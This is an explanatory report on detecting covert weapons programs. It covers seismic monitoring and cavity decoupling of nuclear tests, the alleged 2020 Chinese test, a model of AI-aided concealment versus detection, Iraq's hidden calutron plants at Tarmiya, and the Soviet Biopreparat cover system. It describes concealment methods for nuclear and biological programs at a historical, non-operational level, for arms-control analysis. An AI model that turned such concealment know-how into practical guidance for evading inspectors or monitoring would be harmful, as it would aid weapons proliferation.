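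A large staff also endangers a secret program, because any member might talk or defect. Kemp told MIT News that producing bomb material takes enough people to give traditional intelligence some chance of detecting it, though less in a closed society such as North Korea. His history of the centrifuge slightly weakens this point, since he estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year. A full program would also need people to supply the uranium and make the weapon.

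Scientists can also draw attention to a program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Anyone with a good library can look for such gaps, but only among scientists who were already publishing. A government can avoid leaving a gap by hiring people straight from university, or by having its experts keep publishing on harmless subjects.

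Outsiders may have little to look for at a biological weapons plant except its people and its purpose. The plant grows microbes in ordinary fermentation equipment, which vaccine makers and many other firms also buy. It doesn't separate isotopes, so it needs no unusual supply of electricity, and it gives off no radioactive gas. Even finding the microbe may prove little, because the bacterium that causes anthrax, unlike uranium enriched to 90 percent, occurs naturally in soil in many parts of the world.

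### Ground shock and muffled tests

An underground explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, while an earthquake slides two masses of rock past each other. These motions produce different mixtures of seismic waves, so seismologists can usually tell the two events apart if the signal is strong enough. Depth also helps distinguish them, because nobody can place a bomb ten kilometers underground.

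The worldwide monitoring network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs it. Its sensors also pick up underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air.

Seismologists have published several relations between the yield of an explosion and its magnitude. One that they fitted to Soviet tests in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan is

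m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes. A 1,000-tonne explosion would register 4.45, and a 500-tonne explosion about 4.2. The numbers differ from place to place. In Nevada, for example, the geology weakens the waves, so the same explosion registers lower.

A state can make a nuclear test look smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Normally, the blast crushes and melts the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so the rock flexes without breaking and less of the energy travels away as seismic waves. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the low-frequency signal was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion would have produced, a drop of about 1.8 on the logarithmic magnitude scale. Decoupling can leave other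 traces, however. The state has to remove a lot of rock or salt without anyone noticing, and radioactive gas may still escape after the test.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department publicly accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Another department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details on February 17. The event had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Samaa TV reported that Yeaw said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining and left "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, which he suggested China might have muffled.

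China denied the charge. It signed the 1996 test-ban treaty but has not ratified it, and its last official underground test was in 1996, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In a statement on February 11, China's government urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium on testing.

CTBTO reported that its monitoring network had detected "two very small seismic events" that day at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. It estimated that they were about 60 kilometers from each other, though locations for events this weak are usually imprecise. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

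A magnitude of 2.75 is consistent with a very wide range of yields. Under the Kazakhstan relation, it corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tonnes, but the yield could have been roughly 1,500 tonnes if China had muffled the blast as effectively as the Americans did in Mississippi. Both estimates are rough because seismologists fitted the relation to much larger tests, and neither is evidence that an explosion occurred.

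Independent analysts have not been able to confirm the American account. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of a test in public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images of the test site neither supported nor disproved the allegation. The only event it found in public databases for that day was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometers away.

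PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* describes earlier American suspicions of China. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke publicly of preparations for a low-yield test at Lop Nur, and a 2020 State Department report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors. Blocking the data would be an easy way to hide a small test, but, like a refusal to admit inspectors, it is weak evidence that one took place.

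The allegation may be true, but the public evidence as of February 2026 does not prove it. The United States may have intelligence that it has not released. The treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events and smaller explosions, but only once it is in force, and nine of the countries that must ratify it first had still not done so. Even a confirmed small explosion might not settle the legal argument. Lewis notes that the treaty never defines an explosion, and that China and Russia may believe it permits very small nuclear chain reactions.

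### Whether concealment is outpacing detection

New technology can reduce a program's traces, as the centrifuge did, or make them easier to find. Allison and Herzog built a simulation of this competition between concealment and detection. They score each side, and their Relative Advantage Index is the concealment score minus the detection score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead.

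P then rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. At first, P doubles about every three years in the "Limited AI" scenario, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. In the ordinary case, it gains five points in year three and four points in year seven. In a "moonshot" program, it gains 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six.

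Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide. The chance of detecting each one depends on the index but never falls below 10 percent. In a further version, more states try once concealment is far ahead, which raises the rate of attempts to as much as four times the usual rate. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with extra attempts | Moonshot, with extra attempts |
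|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.17 undetected attempts means a 16 percent chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76 percent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that a moonshot works well against slow or moderate growth in concealment but does little against the fastest growth.

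These results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. With ordinary detectors, the chance of detecting an attempt is about 98 percent when D is ten points ahead and 12 percent when it is ten points behind. If the number of attempts stays constant, we can therefore expect roughly 0.045 undetected attempts for each year that remains after the crossing. In the Limited AI scenario, the crossing comes after 6.3 years, so the remaining 3.7 years give 0.17 expected undetected attempts. In the Transformative AI scenario, a moonshot delays the crossing only from about 1.1 years to 1.4, so the result hardly changes.

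The most encouraging figure in the table, the zero for a moonshot under Limited AI, depends on when the simulation stops. Under Allison and Herzog's equations, concealment overtakes detection in that scenario after about 10.3 years, just after the simulation ends. This has to happen eventually, because they let concealment (P) rise toward 120 while detection (D) stops at 59, or at 82 with a moonshot. A lower ceiling for P, or further detection upgrades after year six, could reverse the long-run outcome.

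The starting scores matter nearly as much, and nobody has measured them. Increasing the starting gap from 30 points to 36 cuts the expected number under Limited AI with ordinary detection from 0.17 to about 0.06, although Allison and Herzog call their results stable when the gap changes by up to 20 percent. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent, because the chance of missing an attempt falls from 90 percent to no lower than 85.

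Allison and Herzog base their estimate of 0.05 attempts a year partly on a count that includes only the secret programs outsiders discovered after 1991, so the true rate may be higher. They present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the table is best read that way.

A single score for concealment also combines traces that AI would affect very differently. Better design software might let a state make parts it would otherwise have to import, so its purchases would reveal less, but the software would do little to hide the heat from a reactor. For the fastest scenario, Allison and Herzog recommend putting more effort into controlling exports, limiting access to AI models, and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. Kemp had already argued for addressing states' motives in 2014, because he thought centrifuges were too easy to build and too hard to find.

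## Iraq before 1991: undeclared enrichment in an inspected country

In the late 1980s Iraq built an enrichment plant that needed far more space and electricity than a centrifuge plant would have. Satellites photographed it, and IAEA inspectors were visiting another site in the same program twice a year. Even so, no outside government worked out what the plant was for until after the 1991 Gulf War.

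Iraq hid a very large nuclear weapons program, though estimates of its size vary. The fullest early account is Davis and Kay (1992), *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Jay Davis, an accelerator expert at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, served on two of the postwar inspection teams in Iraq, and David Kay led three. They estimated the program's total value between 1981 and 1991 at $5–10 billion, with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Kay (1993), in *Eye on Supply*, put the total at $7–12 billion. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, put the cost of enrichment alone at more than $1 billion. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) counted several thousand staff when the program ended.

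### The turn to secret enrichment

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq was due to start it. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

Experts disagree about whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons program before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) dates the program to the early 1970s. Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the program, says he wrote its original plan, which was to put undeclared uranium into the reactor and remove it before each inspection. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether a plan and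 some purchases amount to a program.

Iraq's nuclear work became harder to detect when it moved to buildings that inspectors did not enter. French staff and IAEA inspectors would have visited Osirak regularly. After the raid, Iraq tried and failed to buy a replacement, and it put most of its effort into enriching uranium in those buildings.

Iraq also considered leaving the NPT. According to Kay, its diplomats wanted to stay because withdrawal would draw attention, while its scientists wanted to leave. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who later led the enrichment work, whether membership would hinder the secret program, and Jaffar said it would not. This account comes from Jaffar, who may have embellished it, but membership did not hinder the program for the next ten years.

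### An old method that experts had ruled out

Iraq's main choice was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve a little more tightly than the others, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but abandoned them once gaseous diffusion was working.

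Experts therefore considered the method obsolete, and few thought a new nuclear state would choose it. Intelligence agencies had also always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a large, power-hungry project early on, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and also fault the IAEA and independent experts. Experts had judged calutrons by their performance in World War II. But modern computers and controls could make the machines more reliable, and a government that wants one or two bombs a year may not care much about the cost. Even after inspectors began to uncover the program, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on calutrons.

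At least one outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, wrote in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons to enrich uranium. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, so his account is better evidence that outsiders could have made the inference than that governments ignored a clear warning.

Iraq had good reasons to choose this method. A 1981 Iraqi study noted that scientists had published thorough descriptions of it and that governments did not control exports of the main equipment. Iraq later dropped gaseous diffusion, and its officials told inspectors that this was partly because they did not think they could buy what they needed without attracting attention. The chosen method required a conspicuous plant, but Iraq could disguise a building on its own territory more easily than an order for controlled equipment in Europe.

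### Inspectors at Tuwaitha

Iraq developed its separators at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA checked declared nuclear material twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a former member of the agency's Iraq team, the inspectors mainly covered two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. These areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Four experimental separators began enriching uranium in another building there in the spring of 1988.

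Iraq also cheated at its Soviet-built reactor, which the IAEA did inspect. Beginning in 1988, it irradiated undeclared uranium there and separated about three grams of plutonium. It obtained another three grams from fuel that the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so this episode is weak evidence of whether inspectors would have caught a diversion large enough for a bomb.

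### Disguising Tarmiya

In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. The main building was about 80 by 120 meters and had room for 70 large separators. Two buildings beside it held 132 one-megawatt transformers. The transformers' combined capacity was nearly 90 times the average power a diffusion plant would need to produce one significant quantity a year, although Tarmiya's actual load would have been lower.

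Iraq hid this by bringing the electricity in underground, so satellite photographs showed no power lines going to the site. Albright puts the substation about half a kilometer away, Davis and Kay put it several kilometers away, and Kay later spoke of 25 kilometers of buried line.

Analysts also expected an important secret plant to have security fences and anti-aircraft guns. Tarmiya had neither, because the surrounding area was already a closed military zone. Before the war, American photo interpreters had a weak report from a human source that the site might be nuclear. They found none of the features they were looking for and took Tarmiya for one of the many industrial complexes around Baghdad.

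Kay believes that Iraq knew what American intelligence agencies were looking for. Secret information about American satellites had leaked to the Soviet Union and then reached Iraq. The United States had also shared intelligence with Iraq during its war with Iran, and Iraqi officials could tell from the material how the Americans had collected it. This put Iraq in much the same position as Brown and Cox's attacker, who has seen the defenders' ranking of likely attacks.

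Iraq disguised its purchases too. Its State Electric Establishment ordered iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry as rough castings, and Iraqi workers machined them into their final shape. The drawings sent to the foundry did not suggest a nuclear use, even though a finished magnet weighed more than 50 tons. Each item was ordinary on its own, but Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

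Late in 1987 Iraq decided to copy its Tarmiya enrichment plant at a second site, Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive. Only Iraqis worked on the second plant, so no foreign builder could reveal it. But they reused Tarmiya's plans with small changes, so anyone who recognized one plant could probably recognize the other.

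### The discovery in 1991

When the bombing began in January 1991, the American target list contained only two nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors eventually found more than 20, including 16 they described as main facilities. Tarmiya was on a secondary list as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

Early in the war, an American pilot on a diverted mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building. Photographs taken about two days later showed huge cranes and a crowd of workers removing large discs from the wreckage. The Americans did not know what the discs were, but the Iraqi reaction convinced them that the site was important. They destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings, in heavy raids.

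The bombing did not reveal what the plants had been for. In April the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq left both plants out of its first declarations. By the time the first team reached Tarmiya in May, Iraq had removed the equipment and said it had made transformers there. The inspectors noticed the site had far too much electrical capacity for that. They ruled out centrifuges and missiles but could not establish what the plant had been used for.

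During that first visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project. According to Kay, the engineer had staged his own death on the road to Mosul to protect his family. A journalist published the story within two months, and the regime killed his relatives as far out as second cousins.

Veterans of the Manhattan Project also studied the inspectors' photographs. One, John Googin, worked at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and he quickly recognized that Iraq had been building similar plants. A few people could still identify a calutron plant from photographs, but apparently nobody had asked them to look at Tarmiya before the war.

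Iraq's efforts to hide the equipment then created new evidence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. On June 23 a second team tried to enter the military base where Iraq had taken the equipment. Iraqi guards kept the team out for three days, and the base was empty when the inspectors got in.

On June 28 the inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every earlier visit. The guards refused to let them inspect the compound but allowed a few to climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top, they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the inspectors, but the inspectors kept the film.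 When the UN asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different set of trucks, and inspectors spent two days confirming that these were not the ones in the photographs.

On July 7, under growing pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It still denied trying to design a weapon.

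Documents found in Baghdad disproved that denial. Acting on intelligence, Kay led a team of 45 into two buildings there at dawn on September 23 and 24. The first contained reports on weapon design. The second, across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months, contained personnel and purchasing records for "Petrochemical-3", the program's cover name.

On the first day, Iraqi officials took back most of the documents for about six hours. Iraq later said it had used the time to remove the weapons group's papers, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. On the second day, Iraqi forces held the team in the parking lot, where it remained for four days. The inspectors eventually sent about 70,000 pages to Vienna. These included proof that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons at Al Atheer, which it had described as a materials research center. Iraq admitted to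 weapons research on October 14 and to the purpose of Al Atheer a week later.

### The crash plan of 1990

Even with these documents and almost unlimited legal access, inspectors took another four years to learn of an important part of the program, a crash plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel. Details emerged after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected in August 1995 and Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages it had hidden.

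In August 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to take the highly enriched fuel under IAEA safeguards, extract the uranium, enrich some of it further and build a bomb within six months. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* reports that Iraq could have recovered about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA judged that the plan could have yielded enough by the end of 1991 for a single low-yield device.

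Iraq was not ready to carry out the plan. The further enrichment required a group of 50 centrifuges, but Iraq had only one running in a test stand, according to ISG's *Nuclear*. By January 1991 the scientists were several months behind, and Albright thinks they would not have finished a device before that summer, or possibly the end of the year. A warhead small enough for an Iraqi missile would have taken much longer.

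This was a plan for a breakout because it used declared material, although Iraq did not intend to announce it. The IAEA normally visited twice a year, so inspectors would probably have discovered that fuel was missing within about six months, which was also the time Iraq had allowed for building the bomb. Based on the IAEA's estimates of conversion time, a better-prepared state could have turned fresh fuel of this kind into metal parts within weeks, fast enough to finish between two visits.

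Some outsiders had recognized the danger. Before the war, the Washington Institute reported that, by the most trustworthy estimates, Iraq could build a primitive device from the enriched uranium it had obtained from France. It also mentioned a newspaper report that Israeli intelligence believed Iraq had already assembled a basic weapon. Iraq had not, and outsiders had missed the country's largest enrichment plant.

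### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Davis and Kay's article opens with an estimate that Tarmiya had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. If all 70 large separators had worked as designed, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Later in the article, Davis and Kay write that they do not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 working that well.

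Only eight separators were running when the war began. Iraq had installed about one a month, and installing the other 62 at that pace would have taken until 1996, although Iraq planned to speed up. The plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 4 percent, which contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of a significant quantity.

Albright later studied the program's monthly progress reports, which inspectors had seized in September 1991. In November 1990, Tarmiya's best month, the eight machines produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent. This was about 5 percent of their design output. The machines would presumably have improved, but at that rate all 70 would have needed more than 20 years to produce the 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium that Iraq had set as its first target.

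The inspectors' early estimates were too high partly because they misunderstood an Iraqi term. Iraqi officials said the experimental machines at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35 percent, meaning the share of each production run in which a machine was collecting any enriched uranium. The inspectors thought it meant that the machines ran at full output 35 percent of the time. By Albright's calculation, the machines ran at the equivalent of full output only 15 percent of the time in 1990.

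The program was also badly managed. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the program. Kamel broke Saddam's own rule by buying equipment and expertise abroad, and the program made better progress. In the autumn of 1990 he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the verge of having a bomb.

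Published estimates of Iraq's progress differ partly because they measure different things. For example, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have conducted a full nuclear test before the end of 1991 if there had been no war.

| Estimate | What Iraq would have had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | A full nuclear test | Before the end of 1991 |
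| Davis and Kay | Enough material for one bomb, from Tarmiya | 18 to 30 months |
| Albright | The first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium from Tarmiya | 1992 or mid-1993 at the earliest, probably at least a year or two later |
| Albright and Hamza | A nuclear explosive, given the crash plan | A few months to a year after January 1991 |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Nuclear weapons, if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait | Mid-1990s |

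Davis and Kay's range, counted from January 1991, runs from mid-1992 to mid-1993, close to Albright's earliest dates. Albright's 1992 date also assumes that Iraq would start with low-enriched uranium. An Iraqi study from 1987 was based on a stock of 1.7 tonnes, nearly the same in amount and enrichment as a stock from Italy that Iraq held under safeguards. If Iraq wanted a bomb quickly, the long-term program may therefore also have depended on diverting declared material.

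The slower estimates are more convincing. They rest on records that Iraqis kept for their own use, and Iraqi managers had more reason to exaggerate their output than to understate it. Kay suggested in 1993 that Iraq would have had bombs by the time it invaded Kuwait if it had aimed for three to five weapons instead of twenty a year. The records count against this too, because even a smaller program would have needed working separators.

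Even the slower estimates lead to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer writes of "gross inefficiencies" but also concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability in 1991. Delay helps outsiders only if they use the time to discover the program, and they had not discovered Iraq's work on electromagnetic separation in the nine years it had been under way.

### Why outsiders missed it

Some of the evidence never reached foreign governments. They had not found Rashdiya, the center of Iraq's centrifuge research, and did not bomb it in 1991. They also had few informants, even though thousands of people worked on the program. Iraqi files on defectors, seized by Kay's team, indicated that 85 percent had never gone to Western governments. Those who talked put their relatives in danger, and a large workforce is less likely to expose a secret program in a country that punishes whole families. Staff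 who stayed were also well paid and did not have to fight in the war against Iran.

Analysts also misread other evidence they already had, especially the photographs of Tarmiya. The Pentagon made a similar mistake about Furat, a planned centrifuge plant, which it did not attack because the plant looked like a general industrial site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). Kay blames "mirror imaging", the habit of assuming that another country does things the way one's own does. Inspectors did this too. At Al Atheer, one told Kay that the site could not be for weapons work because it did not meet American workplace safety standards.

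The centrifuge program left clearer evidence, but nobody put it together. ISG says outsiders knew before 1991 that the program existed, though not how large it was. Iraq had bought export-controlled steel and machines with fittings designed for centrifuge parts. By 1990 the West German government was suspicious enough that a company canceled a training course for Iraqi engineers. In Washington, the Commerce Department licensed one shipment to Iraq without consulting the Defense Department because it expected Defense to object. Intelligence agencies could not take into account sales they had not been told about. Politics may also have played a part, since the United States had favored Iraq in its war with Iran.

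Inspectors also did not routinely enter buildings where no nuclear material had been declared, because safeguards covered only declared material. The IAEA could call for a special inspection, but it had never done so, and no government had asked it to in Iraq. Its policy was not to work with intelligence agencies, and Davis and Kay think it would probably have rejected information from them.

Davis and Kay mention these limits in the agency's defense. A year later, Kay was much more critical. He pointed out that the inspectors never asked to enter any of the about 80 other buildings at Tuwaitha. Even a refusal would have been useful information. That criticism seems fair for Tuwaitha, where the inspectors were already present, but it does not apply to Tarmiya. Even with the wider access it gained after 1991, the IAEA would first have needed a reason to look there, and the governments that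 had photographs of the plant thought it was an ordinary factory.

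## The Soviet Union's Biopreparat: weapons work inside a civilian industry

Much of the Soviet biological weapons program worked in buildings that were close to ordinary, unlike Iraq's main enrichment plant, which American analysts saw in photographs and mistook for an ordinary factory. The Soviet buildings belonged to Biopreparat, an organization that did some genuine medical work but mostly developed weapons. Anyone who photographed its laboratories would still have had to work out what the people inside intended to do.

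The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s, mostly in military institutes. President Nixon ended the American program in November 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. By then its leaders had decided to expand their own program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971, and the secret edict ordering the creation of Biopreparat to 1971. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) says the Politburo formed and funded the organization in 1973 and 1974. Both could be right if Biopreparat took two or three years to set up. In 1975, the year the convention took effect, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

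### A civilian organization under military orders

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, did more than any other scientist to start the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas allows that Ovchinnikov may never have said this, but several former weapons scientists also thought he had little personal interest in weapons.

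This history made the cover more convincing, because the Soviet Union did need a modern biotechnology industry. A second edict in 1974 called for one to serve medicine, farming and manufacturing. A foreigner who asked why the country was building so many laboratories could get a partly true answer.

The Ministry of Defense directed the weapons work through its 15th Directorate, which General Yefim Smirnov headed until 1985. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, also had a large role. The general who ran Biopreparat had special access to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The defense ministry kept its own biological institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the health and agriculture ministries also contributed.

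Christopher Davis, who had followed the program for British defense intelligence, counts 52 Biopreparat sites and at least 50,000 staff at its peak, with perhaps another 15,000 at the military institutes. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later defected, put its staff at about 30,000 and the whole Soviet program at about 60,000. Their totals are close, so they disagree mostly about how the staff were divided between Biopreparat and the rest of the program.

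Counts of Biopreparat's sites vary with what they include. Christopher Davis's count of 52 includes workshops, garages and cover operations. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, lists five major facilities: four research institutes and a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. About 40 other facilities included factories that would make weapons only in wartime.

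According to Christopher Davis, civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. He does not say whether this means staff, money or something else, and some research would have been hard to classify, because studying how a microbe causes disease can help both vaccine makers and weapons designers. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough judgment by someone who knew the program well. In so large an organization, even 15 percent was enough real civilian work to show visitors.

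### What the staff knew

Soviet officials gave each secret activity a "legend", or cover story. Biopreparat used two. Local people and most outsiders were told the open legend, that an institute did civilian research. If a regional official became curious about the secrecy, staff could use the second legend, that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. The defensive program, known as Problem 5, really existed, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits such work. Zilinskas found that most of the people working on weapons tasks did not know about the program as a whole or its ultimate purpose.

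Employees who needed to know about the offensive program had a special "F clearance". At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, about 30 of 4,200 employees had one. If the same proportion held everywhere, only about 360 of Biopreparat's 50,000 people would have officially known about the offensive program. Far fewer people could betray its purpose than its payroll suggests, which reduced the risk of exposure that a large staff normally brings.

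Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a child could have failed to understand it. But a guess is less useful to a foreign intelligence service than a document or a direct order. The KGB had two departments in every institute and controlled the documents.

The KGB also gave staff a reason to keep quiet. Former scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg about compulsory briefings where officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. *Pravda* reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that banned the weapons. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty.

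From about 1965 to 1971, the United States used double agents to pass false information about its weapons work to the Soviet military. After 1969, this included the suggestion that a secret American biological program continued. Historians have found no mention of the deception in the available Politburo papers, so it may have made no difference to Soviet leaders, who were suspicious anyway. A Soviet delegation visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

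### Suspicion, and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Western governments had largely stopped looking. After 1969 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and their experts retired or moved to other jobs. Christopher Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. In 1975 the Boston Globe reported American suspicions, based partly on satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union was building new biological weapons plants. But the photographs could not show what the plants would make, and in 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

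In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Early in 1980, after émigré and Western newspapers had reported the deaths, the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military site in the city.

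The meat story seemed plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, and people can catch it by eating infected meat. The best-known scientist to find it credible was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for ending the American weapons program. He discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986. In 1988 a Soviet delegation toured the United States with photographs and autopsy findings and persuaded other American scientists too. One of the delegates was Petr Burgasov, a general who had been a deputy head of the Soviet biological defense program.

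Meselson had some reason to doubt the American government. In 1981 it had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others showed that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, and later research found no sign that the Soviet program had produced the toxins. But he was wrong about Sverdlovsk, where nearly all the evidence he saw had come through people with a reason to lie.

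Independent evidence appeared only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, said military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria, which contradicted the meat story.

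The team also interviewed families to learn where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2, 1979. Bad meat would not have sickened people and animals in a line downwind of a military laboratory. Meselson's team published its findings in 1994 and concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the compound.

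The accident pointed to the military half of the program, not to Biopreparat. It may have made the program harder to find. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet military soon closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, which belonged to the nominally civilian Biopreparat.

### Pasechnik's defection and the quiet protests

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 while visiting France. Accounts differ on where he made contact; Zilinskas writes that he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, puts it in late October, which fits better with the many meetings in Moscow that winter. Pasechnik described the size of Biopreparat and its work on new weapons.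 Britain shared this with the United States but kept his identity from the public until 1994.

Soviet officials realized that Pasechnik could expose them and argued about how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and offering to exchange some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal within days. Hoffman found the papers on this dispute in the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a former Central Committee staff member.

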